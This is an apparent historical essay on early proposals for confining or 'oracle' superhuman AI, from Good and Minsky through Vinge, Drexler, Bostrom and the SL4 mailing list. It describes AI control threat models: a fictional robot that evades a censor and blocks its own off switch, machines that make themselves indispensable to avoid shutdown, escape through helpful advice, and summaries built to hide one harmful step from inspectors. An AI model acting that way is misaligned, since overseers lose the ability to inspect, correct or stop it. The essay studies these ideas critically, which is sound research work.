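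People could ask the machine for its reasons, but they might judge them badly. If people were good at telling sound moral arguments from unsound ones, philosophy would probably have made more progress in 2,500 years. In 1970, for example, Good considered a future in which people were extinct and the surviving machines were not conscious. He gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero, and therefore preferred it to the many past societies in which most people lived in misery, which he scored below zero. A machine that reasoned in the same way might conclude that it would be better to replace a miserable society with unconscious machines. Some readers would call this a mistake and others an uncomfortable truth, and they would have no agreed way to settle the disagreement before acting.

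The best defence of the 1982 plan is that a machine doesn't need a complete ethics to be a truthful assistant. A research student can summarise a debate about justice honestly without having resolved it. If people could build a machine that was honest and would let people switch it off, they could ask it about everything else afterwards. But this depends on the docility proviso again, and docility would have to come first, ultraintelligence second and ethics third. Good's suggestion, at least in the quoted passage, leaves out the first step. He claimed only that nobody could rule the approach out, which is probably true.

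This is the closest Good came to proposing an oracle, since people would question the first machine before designing an ethical one. But he proposed it because philosophy is difficult, not because he thought a machine that answers questions would be safe. Yudkowsky was therefore right about Good. Good had thought about superhuman advisers more than most of his contemporaries, and he saw giving advice as one way such machines could take control.

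### What contemporaries replied

Few people seem to have answered him. Bowden's remark about human brains came before the 1965 paper and was about whether an intelligent machine would be worth building, not whether it would be safe. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, "A. Ed." (presumably an associate editor) objected that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a long time. The editor's example was psychical research, where human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The example now looks poor, and the note did not discuss control, but its general point is a reasonable objection to the idea of an explosion in every science at once.

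In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineering professor in Canada, took up Good's idea in *The Ignorance Explosion*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him as saying that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. He doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict its impact. The quoted passage does not mention docility, the power switch or the association, but if he was right, Good's plan to discuss the safeguards in advance would be hard to carry out.

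The lack of known responses may partly reflect where people have looked. When a reader complained that the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* left out sceptics, its author asked for pre-1993 criticism of these ideas, and the reader named none. But this was only an exchange in blog comments, and reviews or letters in old journals could still turn up.

The 1970 paper seems to have had the least influence. It attracted some attention for letting slip details of Good's secret wartime work with Turing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), which lists it among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion, was apparently the first article to cite it for its ideas about superhuman machines. The 1965 paper had more influence. Vinge quoted its definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), though he complained that Good had not followed his idea through.

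According to Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good himself wrote in 1998 that the word "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, as Cade had argued in 1966.

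## Minsky and Fredkin on machines that are told what we want

Two years after Good suggested asking a machine to solve ethics, Marvin Minsky imagined people asking one what they wanted most. He did so in an afterword to Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a short novel about computer vandals who roam a worldwide network as if it were a land of magic. In the story, the American government has relied for thirty years on programs that allocate money, suggest laws and outline military strategy. A stranger called the Mailman, who turns out to be a machine with motives of its own, has been altering these programs. Investigators find out only because a few departments still keep their main records on paper, and about 30 per cent of the programs they can check show tampering. Officials could have rejected a suggested law, but they didn't know that the suggestions had changed.

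Most of Minsky's afterword is about the human mind, and only a few paragraphs concern the risks of AI. *StillTrueNames*, a web page about a later reprint, dates it to 1983, but the book's copyright notice gives 1984. Minsky dated two other versions October 1, 1984, a "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue and *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*. He marked the second, which is the one on the web, as "considerably revised", so quotations from it may not reflect his view in 1984. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", for example, is not in the book.

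### Leaving the means to a servant

Minsky expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead state their intentions in words, gestures or examples, leaving "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" to write the detailed code. He looked forward to this because he thought users care only about what a program does, not how it works. But he saw three serious risks. The book begins with people's mistakes about their own wishes, while his other two versions begin with the danger of delegating.

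Minsky wrote that it is "always dangerous to leave much choice of means to any servants", programmed or not. The more methods a servant may use, he argued, the more accidents can happen, and people may learn too late that the servant misread their goal. Like Wiener, he cited the story "The Monkey's Paw".

Suppose a shop owner tells a program to reduce unpaid bills. If the program can only send reminders, it will at worst annoy the customers. If it can also change the terms of sale and edit the accounts, it can follow the same order by refusing credit to everyone or marking every bill as paid. Wiener advised getting the purpose right, but this example suggests that people could also restrict the methods. Allowing a machine only to print its plan would be an extreme restriction, and Minsky did not propose it.

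Minsky's program-writing system would count as a tool if it handed over the finished code without running it, since the user could read the code first. But Minsky liked the idea because users would not have to read it. Someone who runs ten thousand unread lines has left the choice of means to the system almost as completely as if the system had run them itself.

Minsky also pointed out that people delegate in this way whenever they walk. To turn a corner, a walker tips towards the inside of the turn, starts to fall, and catches himself on the next step. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints take part, yet all he consciously thinks is "Go that way!" This doesn't refute the warning about servants, because legs have only a few ways of turning a corner, while a large program has many more ways of reaching its goal. A walker also notices at once if he falls over, but people may not notice a program's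 mistakes for months.

### Wishes that nobody has yet formed

The second risk Minsky described was self-deception. People like to say, "I know what I would want, but I can't quite express it clearly enough". He thought this assumed a self with "pure and unmixed wishes" that only needed a better connection to the outside world. In his view, a mind is a society of many parts with different jobs and purposes, so there may be no single wish to express.

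Minsky doubted that people have fully formed desires, so *History of AI Risk Thought* understates his worry when it summarises it as a difficulty in "expressing our true desires". The father in "The Monkey's Paw" knew what he wanted, and a paw that granted wishes as they were meant could have given it to him. But a woman might want both to take a job in a distant city and to live near her parents. She can describe both wishes perfectly and still not know what to tell the machine. If she tells it to arrange the life she wants, it has to settle the conflict for her, and either choice will give her something she really wanted.

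### The genie's first task

Minsky said the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that made themselves more and more powerful. Good had expected people to want better machines for what the machines could do. Minsky added that people would also want to avoid working out their own desires. If a genie offered three wishes, he asked, wouldn't the first be, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!"

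Someone who uses a first wish to ask the genie what to wish for is treating it as an oracle, since it only has to answer. Minsky treated the question as a symptom of the danger, because people who ask it are giving up the choice of goals as well as the choice of means. They also have two wishes left, and the obvious second wish is for whatever the genie just named. The person still gives the order, but is only repeating what the machine said.

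It would also be hard to tell whether the genie was right. Suppose it tells the woman that she most wants to live near her parents. She turns down the job, and a year later she is happy. She can't go back and take the job, so she can't tell whether the genie knew her well or whether she would have been just as happy in the city.

Human advisers have the same problem, and people still benefit from their advice. A friend might point out that the woman visits her parents every weekend and has left the job offer unanswered for a month, then let her draw her own conclusion. An oracle could do the same. Minsky's genie is a good argument against asking a machine for a verdict on one's wishes, but a much weaker one against asking it to help one think about them.

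Minsky added that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such powerful machines to put their own goals first. His examples, all from fiction, were Jones's Colossus, Arthur C. Clarke's computer HAL, the Mailman, and the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from themselves. These stories illustrate his claim, but he gave no argument that so slight an accident would be enough.

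### Whether informing is a way of acting

Later in the afterword, while explaining consciousness rather than machine safety, Minsky wrote that knowing things is no use to us "unless our knowledge tells us what to do". He argued that brains evolved to meet needs such as food and defence, and that this is why people can hardly see a hammer except as something to hammer with.

The remark is still a problem for anyone who wants a machine to inform people without acting on the world. If Minsky is right, every useful answer affects what somebody does, so a machine whose answers had no effect might be perfectly safe, but nobody would pay for it.

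The best reply is that people can use knowledge to decide what to do only in combination with their goals. A fisherman can use a tide table to decide when to sail, a swimmer can use the same table to decide when to stay out of the water, and a smuggler can use it to decide when to land. The printer of the table makes none of these decisions. Minsky's revised version is closer to this view, because he wrote there that knowledge "helps to tell us what to do".

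The reply works well for the tide table because it lists every tide and leaves the reader to choose. A machine that answers "When should I sail?" picks one hour, based on its estimate of what the fisherman wants. If he also asks the machine what he wants, it supplies the goal too. The difference between informing and acting therefore gets smaller as the machine makes more of the choices, though it doesn't disappear, because the fisherman can still stay in the harbour.

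### Fredkin's Sam and George

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people would learn much from advanced machines. *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, records his example of two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, who stand close together so that they can exchange data quickly. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. By the time the person finishes the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam has no way of explaining this conversation to the person, so he replies, "Things in general". Fredkin expected little communication with people unless the machines "condescend to talk to us".

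He was exaggerating, at least for any speed he named. Elsewhere he spoke of a machine "a million times smarter than you". If Sam talked a million times faster than a person, he would get through about twelve days of conversation in a second, a tiny part of all human speech. People can also summarise twelve days of talk. A negotiator might say, "We agreed to sell the factory, and the price is still open."

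A fast machine could summarize its reasoning for us, but we could not check the summary against all the steps behind it. Reading a million steps at one per second, without sleeping, would take nearly twelve days. MYCIN could show a doctor the rules behind its advice because it had only a few hundred. A much faster machine has to leave almost everything out of its summary, and it decides what to leave out.

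If the machine were fast, the readable report that Karnofsky wanted from a tool would have to be a short summary, with the option of asking about any part of it. A user who checked 100 steps at random out of a million would almost certainly find a fault that affected one step in twenty. But her chance of finding a single bad step would be only one in 10,000, and that step might be enough to ruin the plan. Spot checks therefore help against general carelessness but offer little protection against a machine that hides one thing.

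### Cures, plugs and McCarthy's solution

Fredkin thought machines with independent goals would come eventually, "no matter what we do", and that pulling the plug would not help. A machine that smart could prevent that, for instance by handing out "a few tidbits, like the cure for this and that". Unlike Good's machine of 1970, which had to get the right operators appointed, Fredkin's could protect itself with true and useful answers, because a hospital expecting more cures would have a strong reason to keep it running.

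Fredkin also mentioned "McCarthy's solution of asking an artificial intelligence what we should do". This is the closest thing to evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about McCarthy, since it suggests that McCarthy saw a machine adviser as an answer to some danger. But it is a single phrase from an interview with Fredkin, who had just been talking about nuclear war and biological hazards as well as AI. The phrase doesn't show that McCarthy wanted the machine limited to giving advice, or that he thought this would make it safe. It is a reason to look further in McCarthy's papers, but it isn't enough to reverse the judgement on him.

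Fredkin objected that McCarthy's solution assumed the "good guys" would have the machine first. Computers were becoming so cheap, he said, that a paper boy would one day be able to buy a powerful one with a month's savings. Somebody working alone could then build an AI and ignore any restrictions large laboratories had accepted. Fredkin thought society could find such a person only by using another AI.

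According to Fredkin, his colleagues got annoyed when he raised these matters. Some told him to wait until the prospect of AI was more obvious. Others agreed with him but said it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. This is only Fredkin's account, but it may help explain why Good's warnings drew so few printed replies. Minsky was more sympathetic. He told McCorduck that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe.

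### The robot that would not answer

Minsky returned to these problems in fiction in the 1990s. He wrote *The Turing Option* (1992) with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison, who cut two of Minsky's chapters because he and the editor thought they slowed the story down. In these chapters, a programmer named Brian builds a robot called Robin and asks it to play chess. The game stalls, and a supervising program gives Robin the goal of preventing anything from interfering with chess. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin slashes his arm.

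Brian then adds a censor to block any action that might injure someone. It stops Robin from connecting the switch to a high-voltage line. Robin welds a metal plate over the switch and tries again. This time the censor allows it, because the covered switch no longer looks dangerous. When Brian gives the censor more foresight, Robin blunts the tools, cuts up the cables, and welds all the hard objects into one lump so that nobody can use them as clubs.

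In the next failure, Robin only has to answer a question. Brian's colleague Ben asks what it has concluded about a robbery. Robin has made an important discovery but refuses to reveal it, because "my answer might disappoint you". Ben says he will suffer more if he isn't told. Unable to resolve the conflict, Robin deletes the file, then others that might cause pain, and finally all of them, since it can't prove that any file is harmless.

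A strict rule against harm suits an oracle poorly, because almost any informative answer might hurt somebody. But an oracle that ignored the effects of its answers would tell a poisoner what dose to use. Its designers would have to decide which effects it should consider, which is much the same problem as choosing goals for a machine that acts.

In a later version, Robin does fifty-five years' worth of thinking in a few days, and Brian estimates that he understands "maybe ten percent" of its programs. Robin can now explain itself fluently, and it admits that it learned good manners because problems are easier to solve when people cooperate, or at least don't interfere. A psychiatrist who questions Robin about its motives suspects that it is fooling her. Fredkin had worried that machines would not bother to talk to people, but a machine that talks well and wants their cooperation may be harder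 to judge than Sam.

Brian decides that "simple commandments just don't work" with machines this clever. He gives Robin a copy of his own instincts, and by the end Robin is about to install a copy of his conscience. After the injury to his arm, though, Brian had unplugged Robin's body before restarting the computer, and had used the display to find out what went wrong. Until he reconnected the body soon afterward, the machine could only inform him. Minsky clearly knew that a programmer could do this, but he looked for the solution in better goals, so on this evidence Yudkowsky was right about him too.

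## Drexler's confined machines and Vinge's objections

Minsky later chaired the doctoral committee of Eric Drexler, an engineer at MIT, according to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). In 1993 Vinge credited Drexler with a plan for using machines more intelligent than people. The machines would work behind a physical barrier or under built-in rules, and people would examine their results before using them. Good had imagined superhuman advisers but hadn't restricted them. MYCIN's builders had left the decision to a doctor, but superhuman machines weren't their concern. Drexler's plan, as Vinge described it, restricted a superhuman machine for safety, but Vinge thought it would fail.

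### Technical and social AI

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines about the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Drexler discusses AI because somebody would have to design everything the assemblers made.

Drexler distinguished technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, for example by designing engines or computer chips, from social AI, which would talk to people and understand what they meant. One could arrive well before the other, so a machine might design an excellent heart valve without being able to discuss it with a patient.

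One of his examples was Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a space-war game tournament, and the fleet beat every human opponent. EURISKO ran overnight, and Lenat reviewed its results each morning, keeping the promising ideas and throwing out the poor ones.

Drexler used the distinction mainly to make a forecast. He thought engineering programs could transform technology even if no machine could hold a conversation. He also thought these programs might run about a million times faster than a human brain on hardware built by assemblers, so that a year's design work would take about half a minute.

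His general answer to how people could trust such systems was that a reliable system can have unreliable parts. Suppose three computers each give the wrong answer once in a thousand times, and the user accepts any answer that at least two of them agree on. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong only about three times in a million. Copies of the same program don't fail independently, because they share its mistakes, so Drexler wanted the parts to differ in design. For AI, his model was human institutions, which get fairly dependable work from people who check one another. This approach works better against errors than against bad intentions, since three machines with different designs could still have the same reason to mislead their users.

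Drexler proposed something stricter for assemblers, the sealed assembler laboratory. Researchers could try almost anything in this tiny workspace. Its barrier would let information in and out but would not let any assembler or product escape, and any attempt to break in would destroy the contents.

### What Vinge attributed to Drexler

Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event "the Singularity" and expected progress after it to become so fast and strange that people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

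According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and that they threatened the human status quo. But Drexler argued that people could safely examine and use the machines' results by embedding the machines "in rules or physical confinement". Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

*Engines of Creation* supports this account only in part. Its sealed laboratory closely matches Vinge's description of physical confinement, but Drexler designed it to hold assemblers, which can't argue with the people confining them. Vinge's citation of the book doesn't settle whether Drexler also proposed confining AI this way, because Vinge attached it to a remark about how far technology might go, two sentences before the confinement plan, and gave no page for the plan itself. Vinge may have extended the sealed laboratory to AI himself, or he may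 have known from elsewhere that Drexler had done so, so the AI version is best treated as Vinge's report of Drexler's opinion.

The comparison with Good is fair. Good's proviso depended on the machine being docile, and he didn't say what people should do if it wasn't. The plan Vinge described instead needs a strong barrier and careful examiners.

Vinge also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his idea. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people would design the first such machine and could try to choose its aims, as rabbits never could with people. Still, the less intelligent party is usually in a bad position to give orders.

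### Escape by helpful advice

Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought there was "little doubt" that the prisoner, over years of his own time, could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set him free.

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than his masters, he lives through a year in about 31.6 seconds of their time and five years in under three minutes. If they leave for a day, he has more than 2,700 years to plan his next message.

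The difference in speed also works against the prisoner, because it gives him a great deal of time to prepare but very little new evidence about the people he has to persuade. In 158 seconds, a master who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 660 words. The prisoner can spend five years polishing a page and a half, but his master then takes five years of the prisoner's time to read it. If the masters answer once a day, the prisoner receives thirty answers in a month, the same number as a prisoner who thinks at normal speed, and he experiences each wait as about 2,700 years.

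Vinge also thought such a fast mind would probably "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time. If so, advice that took the masters two months to carry out would come too late to free it, unless somebody had restarted the machine.

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's essay. He invited 34 people to comment, including Drexler, Good and Minsky, and thirteen did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments by eight people, but none by Drexler, Good or Minsky. Most of the debate was about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how quickly the world would change afterwards, but several of the arguments also apply to the prisoner. The philosopher Max More wrote that a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait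 for experimental results and would still need slower minds to cooperate with it.

Vinge himself did not think speed was enough. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that only runs faster, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of life at high speed. Speed alone wouldn't enable a dog to persuade its captors to release it either. The prisoner's best advantage is that he is human and knows what his masters hope for, fear and will overlook.

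Drexler's technical AI might lack this advantage. A machine that understood metals and pumps, but didn't know that a reader could be flattered or frightened, would struggle to write persuasive advice. Vinge imagined a confined machine with good social skills, so his argument works best against social AI.

It would be hard to keep a useful machine ignorant of people, though. To design a kitchen, it needs information about how high people can reach and what they do when a pan catches fire. The machine can also get a design past its examiners without persuading them of anything, if they fail to see what one of the design's parts is for.

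### Examining the results

The confinement plan therefore depends heavily on how well people can examine the machines' output. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge reduced his theory to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. People can't properly examine results they don't understand.

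A machine can be less understandable without being completely mysterious. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. In the email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney compared people with butterflies. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, yet it survives by keeping away from large animals, including people with nets. People might likewise protect themselves with simple rules about machines whose thinking they couldn't follow. For example, a laboratory could refuse to build any design with a part its engineers couldn't explain.

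Such a rule would be much safer than guessing the machine's intentions, but it would exclude some excellent designs. If nobody understood why the best new battery worked, the laboratory would have to do without it while a less careful rival sold it.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email debate, remarked that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 any more. Airlines still fly them because one team checks the wings, another the engines and another the wiring. Dividing the work this way would let people examine much larger results than any one of them could alone. However, the engineers checking a 747 are looking for honest mistakes. A cunning designer could make each part pass its own inspection but create a danger that appeared only when the parts worked together.

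### Whether the machine wants to leave

Vinge's thought experiment assumes that the machine wants to get out, which readers may not notice because almost anyone locked in a house would want the same. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, questioned this kind of assumption in his 1998 comment. He thought it a mistake to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt", since that was at most a law of human psychology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and suggested that very intelligent machines might also have no inclination to take over other people's affairs.

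Bostrom illustrated his point with a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a machine, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. It could make very few benches in a sealed room, so it would have a reason to get out even though it had no pride and did not resent captivity.

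Vinge's argument therefore requires a machine with a goal it could pursue better outside its confinement, though the machine need not want freedom for its own sake. A program that designs the pump its user asked for, prints the drawing and stops has no such goal. Vinge gave no reason to think that every superhuman machine would have one.

His word "incidentally" suggests another way out, which doesn't depend on the machine's goals. Suppose a hospital asks a confined machine how to diagnose patients faster, and the honest answer is to connect the machine to the patients' records and to the monitors in every ward. The hospital makes these connections because the advice is good, and the machine is no longer confined, even though it planned nothing. The next hospital will probably do the same.

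The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), changes "helpful advice" to "a way to escape", which suggests a prisoner picking a lock. This obscures the role of advice, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a machine's answers, because a laboratory can fit better locks but can't stop taking advice without giving up its reason for having the machine.

### Safe rules and competition

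Vinge had a different argument against rules built into the machine's mind, such as Asimov's Laws. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. He regretted this, because he found Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish ("whatever that means") and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free.

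Some safety rules make a machine more useful. A lorry is more useful with brakes than without them, and a bank would pay extra for an accounting program that could not transfer money to strangers. Other rules reduce what a machine can achieve. The laboratory that rejected every design it couldn't explain would lose the new battery. Vinge needed to show that all or most of the rules necessary for safety reduce what a machine can achieve, but he only said that he thought so.

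It also matters who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an unrestricted trading program earns its owner £120 million a year and a restricted one earns £100 million, but the unrestricted program has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing £500 million of damage. If the owner has to pay for the damage, the unrestricted program is worth £70 million a year on average, and he will prefer the restricted one. If other people bear the cost, he will prefer the unrestricted one. Competition favours dangerous machines when their owners don't have to pay for the damage or when they underestimate the risk. Liability laws could make owners pay, but no fine would be large enough for a machine that might destroy society.

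Vinge didn't believe rivals could solve the problem by agreement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This is hard to reconcile with his argument about the prisoner. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the first country to build one gains no advantage over its rivals, because it loses control along with them. Governments that fully believed Vinge would have no reason to race, and each would want the others to stop. Racing makes sense for a government that thinks he is wrong about control, or that expects its own engineers to succeed where others would fail. Unfortunately, one such government might be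 enough for the machine to be built.

Countries have sometimes agreed to give up dangerous technology, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but didn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. An agreement about AI would be equally weak if countries couldn't see what others were building.

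How easily inspectors could detect a project to build a superhuman machine depends on what the machine requires. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen when he took part in the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues, thought he could build an intelligence beyond human level within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project". With much less computing power, such as a substantial fraction of the Internet of the time, he thought it would take about ten. Inspectors could look for a project of that size, as they could for a large weapons factory, but they would have almost no chance of finding Fredkin's paper boy.

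The competition argument is a good reason to doubt that companies will adopt costly rules by themselves. It doesn't prove that rivals can't agree on rules, and Vinge was much more certain that they can't than his evidence justified.

### Amplification instead of an oracle

Yudkowsky was right about Vinge. Vinge knew of the proposal to use superhuman machines only for results that people had examined, and he did not think it would work. But his essay also shows that the idea was circulating by 1993, and that Drexler, whom Yudkowsky did not name, apparently took it seriously as a safeguard.

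Vinge thought that people could neither prevent superhuman intelligence nor confine it, so he looked for ways to influence how it began and proposed putting more effort into intelligence amplification. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He thought amplification would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He did not want anyone to abandon AI research, which he expected to help amplification and to benefit from it.

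Vinge suggested several projects that ordinary computer science departments could start at once. One was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out whether a team could outplay either one alone. The world champion Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Much as Licklider had expected of his partnership, the teams were an improvement for some years, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

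Another project concerned decision support systems, programs that help managers and officials choose between courses of action. Vinge complained that research on them "may be too focussed on systems that are oracular". He wanted a more symmetrical arrangement, in which the program gives the user information and the user also gives the program guidance. Suppose a shipping manager's program lists the three cheapest routes for a cargo. If the system is oracular, she can only take one of them or ignore the list. In a symmetrical system, she can tell the program that the crew is exhausted, or that she distrusts the weather forecast for the northern route, and it will search again using that information.

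Vinge used "oracular" to mean that information flowed mostly one way. He was discussing how to make ordinary office software more useful. His symmetrical system would still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the manager decides where the ship goes. It would probably also be safer as long as the program is less intelligent than she is, since someone who helps work out a plan is more likely to notice a bad assumption in it. With a superhuman program, her guidance could make the system less safe, because every remark about the crew or the forecast would reveal something about what persuades her. The prisoner in Vinge's locked house had little of this kind of information.

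Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that it was not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led people to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human being. Amplification avoids the division between prisoner and masters for those who take part in it, but everyone else would live beside much faster minds that were not confined.

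By September 1998, Vinge thought amplification was less likely than two other outcomes. In the email debate, he ranked first a very sudden change that would begin in large networks of small computer processes. Second was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complicated software. Amplification tied for third with what he had described as a very gentle change, in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into a single large organism.

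## Oracle AI on mailing lists and in papers, 2000 to 2010

Vinge described a confined superhuman adviser in 1993 but did not name it. The name "Oracle AI" and a standard set of objections came from internet mailing lists. The Extropians list was for people who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2000, was for people who wanted to discuss superhuman AI in detail. *History of AI Risk Thought* traces both Oracle AI and Friendly AI to early discussions like these. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for people. Some list members thought an oracle would be easier to build than a Friendly AI.

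### Brown's tool without a self

In December 1998 Yudkowsky had a design for a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite its own code until it was more intelligent than any person. On the Extropians list, Billy Brown (1998) agreed with him that people could not impose lasting restrictions on a program that complicated if it could also modify itself. He then asked why anyone should build such a program, since it would be extremely dangerous. He proposed following Yudkowsky's design with three changes. The program would have a single goal and stop running once it achieved that goal. It would not think about its own thinking. It could write and modify other programs, but it could not change its own code while running.

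Brown wrote that the result would be "a very powerful tool, rather than a sentient being". He expected it to improve more slowly than a seed AI, but thought people could build it much sooner and use it for most of the same purposes, including writing better AIs. The next day, he explained that he wanted people to take care over the order in which they built the parts of a sentient AI, not to rule it out forever. He suggested that they could start with a very limited code-writing program, like the wizards in Microsoft Access, and sell a better one to pay for further research.

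Brown used the word "tool" more than thirteen years before Karnofsky's essay, and safety was one of his reasons. But he restricted the program's goals and self-knowledge and did not say that it should only produce information. If the program could order supplies and direct robots, and its single goal was to eliminate malaria, it would be an agent until the last case was cured. The stopping rule also doesn't help with a goal that is never complete, such as keeping a city's electricity running.

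Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, arguing that the missing features were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. A program that solves a large problem may have to break it into smaller ones, each with a goal the programmers did not supply. To learn which of its methods work, it has to observe its own performance. Without this ability, he wrote, Lenat's EURISKO would "collapse in a heap". And if people had to install every improvement themselves, a program that didn't understand itself could hardly explain the changes to them. He thought Brown was asking for "something that can do things we can't, but predictable enough to be safe", and doubted that anyone could have both.

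Samuel's checkers program is a partial counterexample. It learned from its own performance and beat Samuel, but it never did anything except play checkers. Samuel could not predict its next move, yet he knew it would be a move in checkers. A machine that only answered questions would be predictable in the same limited sense, because people would know that it would print an answer even if they could not predict which one. Whether that is safe enough depends on how people use its answers.

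In 1998, Yudkowsky argued for building a seed AI soon rather than for caution, because he expected tiny self-copying machines to destroy humanity otherwise. He told Brown that he would trust an AI over any of them.

### Bostrom's five-second answer

In a December 2005 discussion of "passive AI" on the SL4 mailing list, Michael Wilson wrote that a proposal reminded him of Nick Bostrom's preferred option of building an "Oracle". Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred option" might be too strong because he did not have a settled opinion. Wilson evidently expected readers to connect the word with Bostrom, which supports the later attribution of the name to Bostrom. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom had instead recommended giving a superintelligence friendliness as its top goal.

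Bostrom argued for an oracle because its goal seemed easier to specify. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, which he called humanity's "extrapolated volition", and then act on it. Bostrom suggested, roughly, that the machine should instead find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages.

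These limits have the advantage that an engineer can time five seconds, list the circuits and count the pages without a theory of what is good for humanity. But a mind a million times faster than a person's gets through about 58 days of thinking in five seconds, and ten pages are enough for a detailed plan. The limits apply only while the machine is working out its answer, so they don't restrict what people do afterwards. "Most accurate" is also a clear instruction when someone asks for the boiling point of a compound, but a vague one when someone asks how to reduce poverty.

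Bostrom was aware of some of this, and said people would still need safe rules to prevent crude failures, such as a machine turning the universe into computing hardware. Once they had an oracle, they could ask it for drugs to cure cancer or for advice on building more ambitious AI. He thought it would be better to ask a superintelligence about the consequences of various actions than to launch a machine that might transform the world and hope for the best. Bostrom proposed an oracle for safety's sake much more clearly than Drexler, whose proposal readers have to reconstruct from a few lines by Vinge.

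Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than any of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI proposals, but still tremendously dangerous. Anyone who asked it for a plan would be letting it reshape the world through them. He thought it would be hopelessly naive to let the public use one, because some fool would soon ask how to build a seed AI to help with his personal goals. But he thought an oracle built in secret by careful, moral researchers would make a Friendly AI project safer.

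Bostrom replied that every approach has this problem, since it is also hard to make sure that the best people build the first AI. He added that someone unwise enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably build a dangerous AI directly if he had no oracle. That may be true of a laboratory that could build either machine, but members of the public who could never write an AI themselves could still copy one from an oracle's answer. Bostrom also wanted to limit the right to ask questions, so he and Wilson disagreed less than Wilson's language suggests.

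In his 2004 plan, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it before the AI acted. Bostrom suggested that if the people questioning an oracle worried about having such responsibility, they could ask the oracle how to deal with it. This has the same flaw as Good's docility proviso, because the questioners would be relying on the machine for advice about how far to rely on it.

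Stuart Armstrong, later a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, supported Bostrom's main point in *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* (2011) by comparing what political enemies would want from each kind of machine. They would give completely different orders to a machine that acts, but each would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. An oracle's builders could therefore agree on a design without settling whose values were right. A commenter asked whose questions would be safe to answer. Armstrong's comparison doesn't answer this, because two enemies with identical oracles could each ask how to defeat the other.

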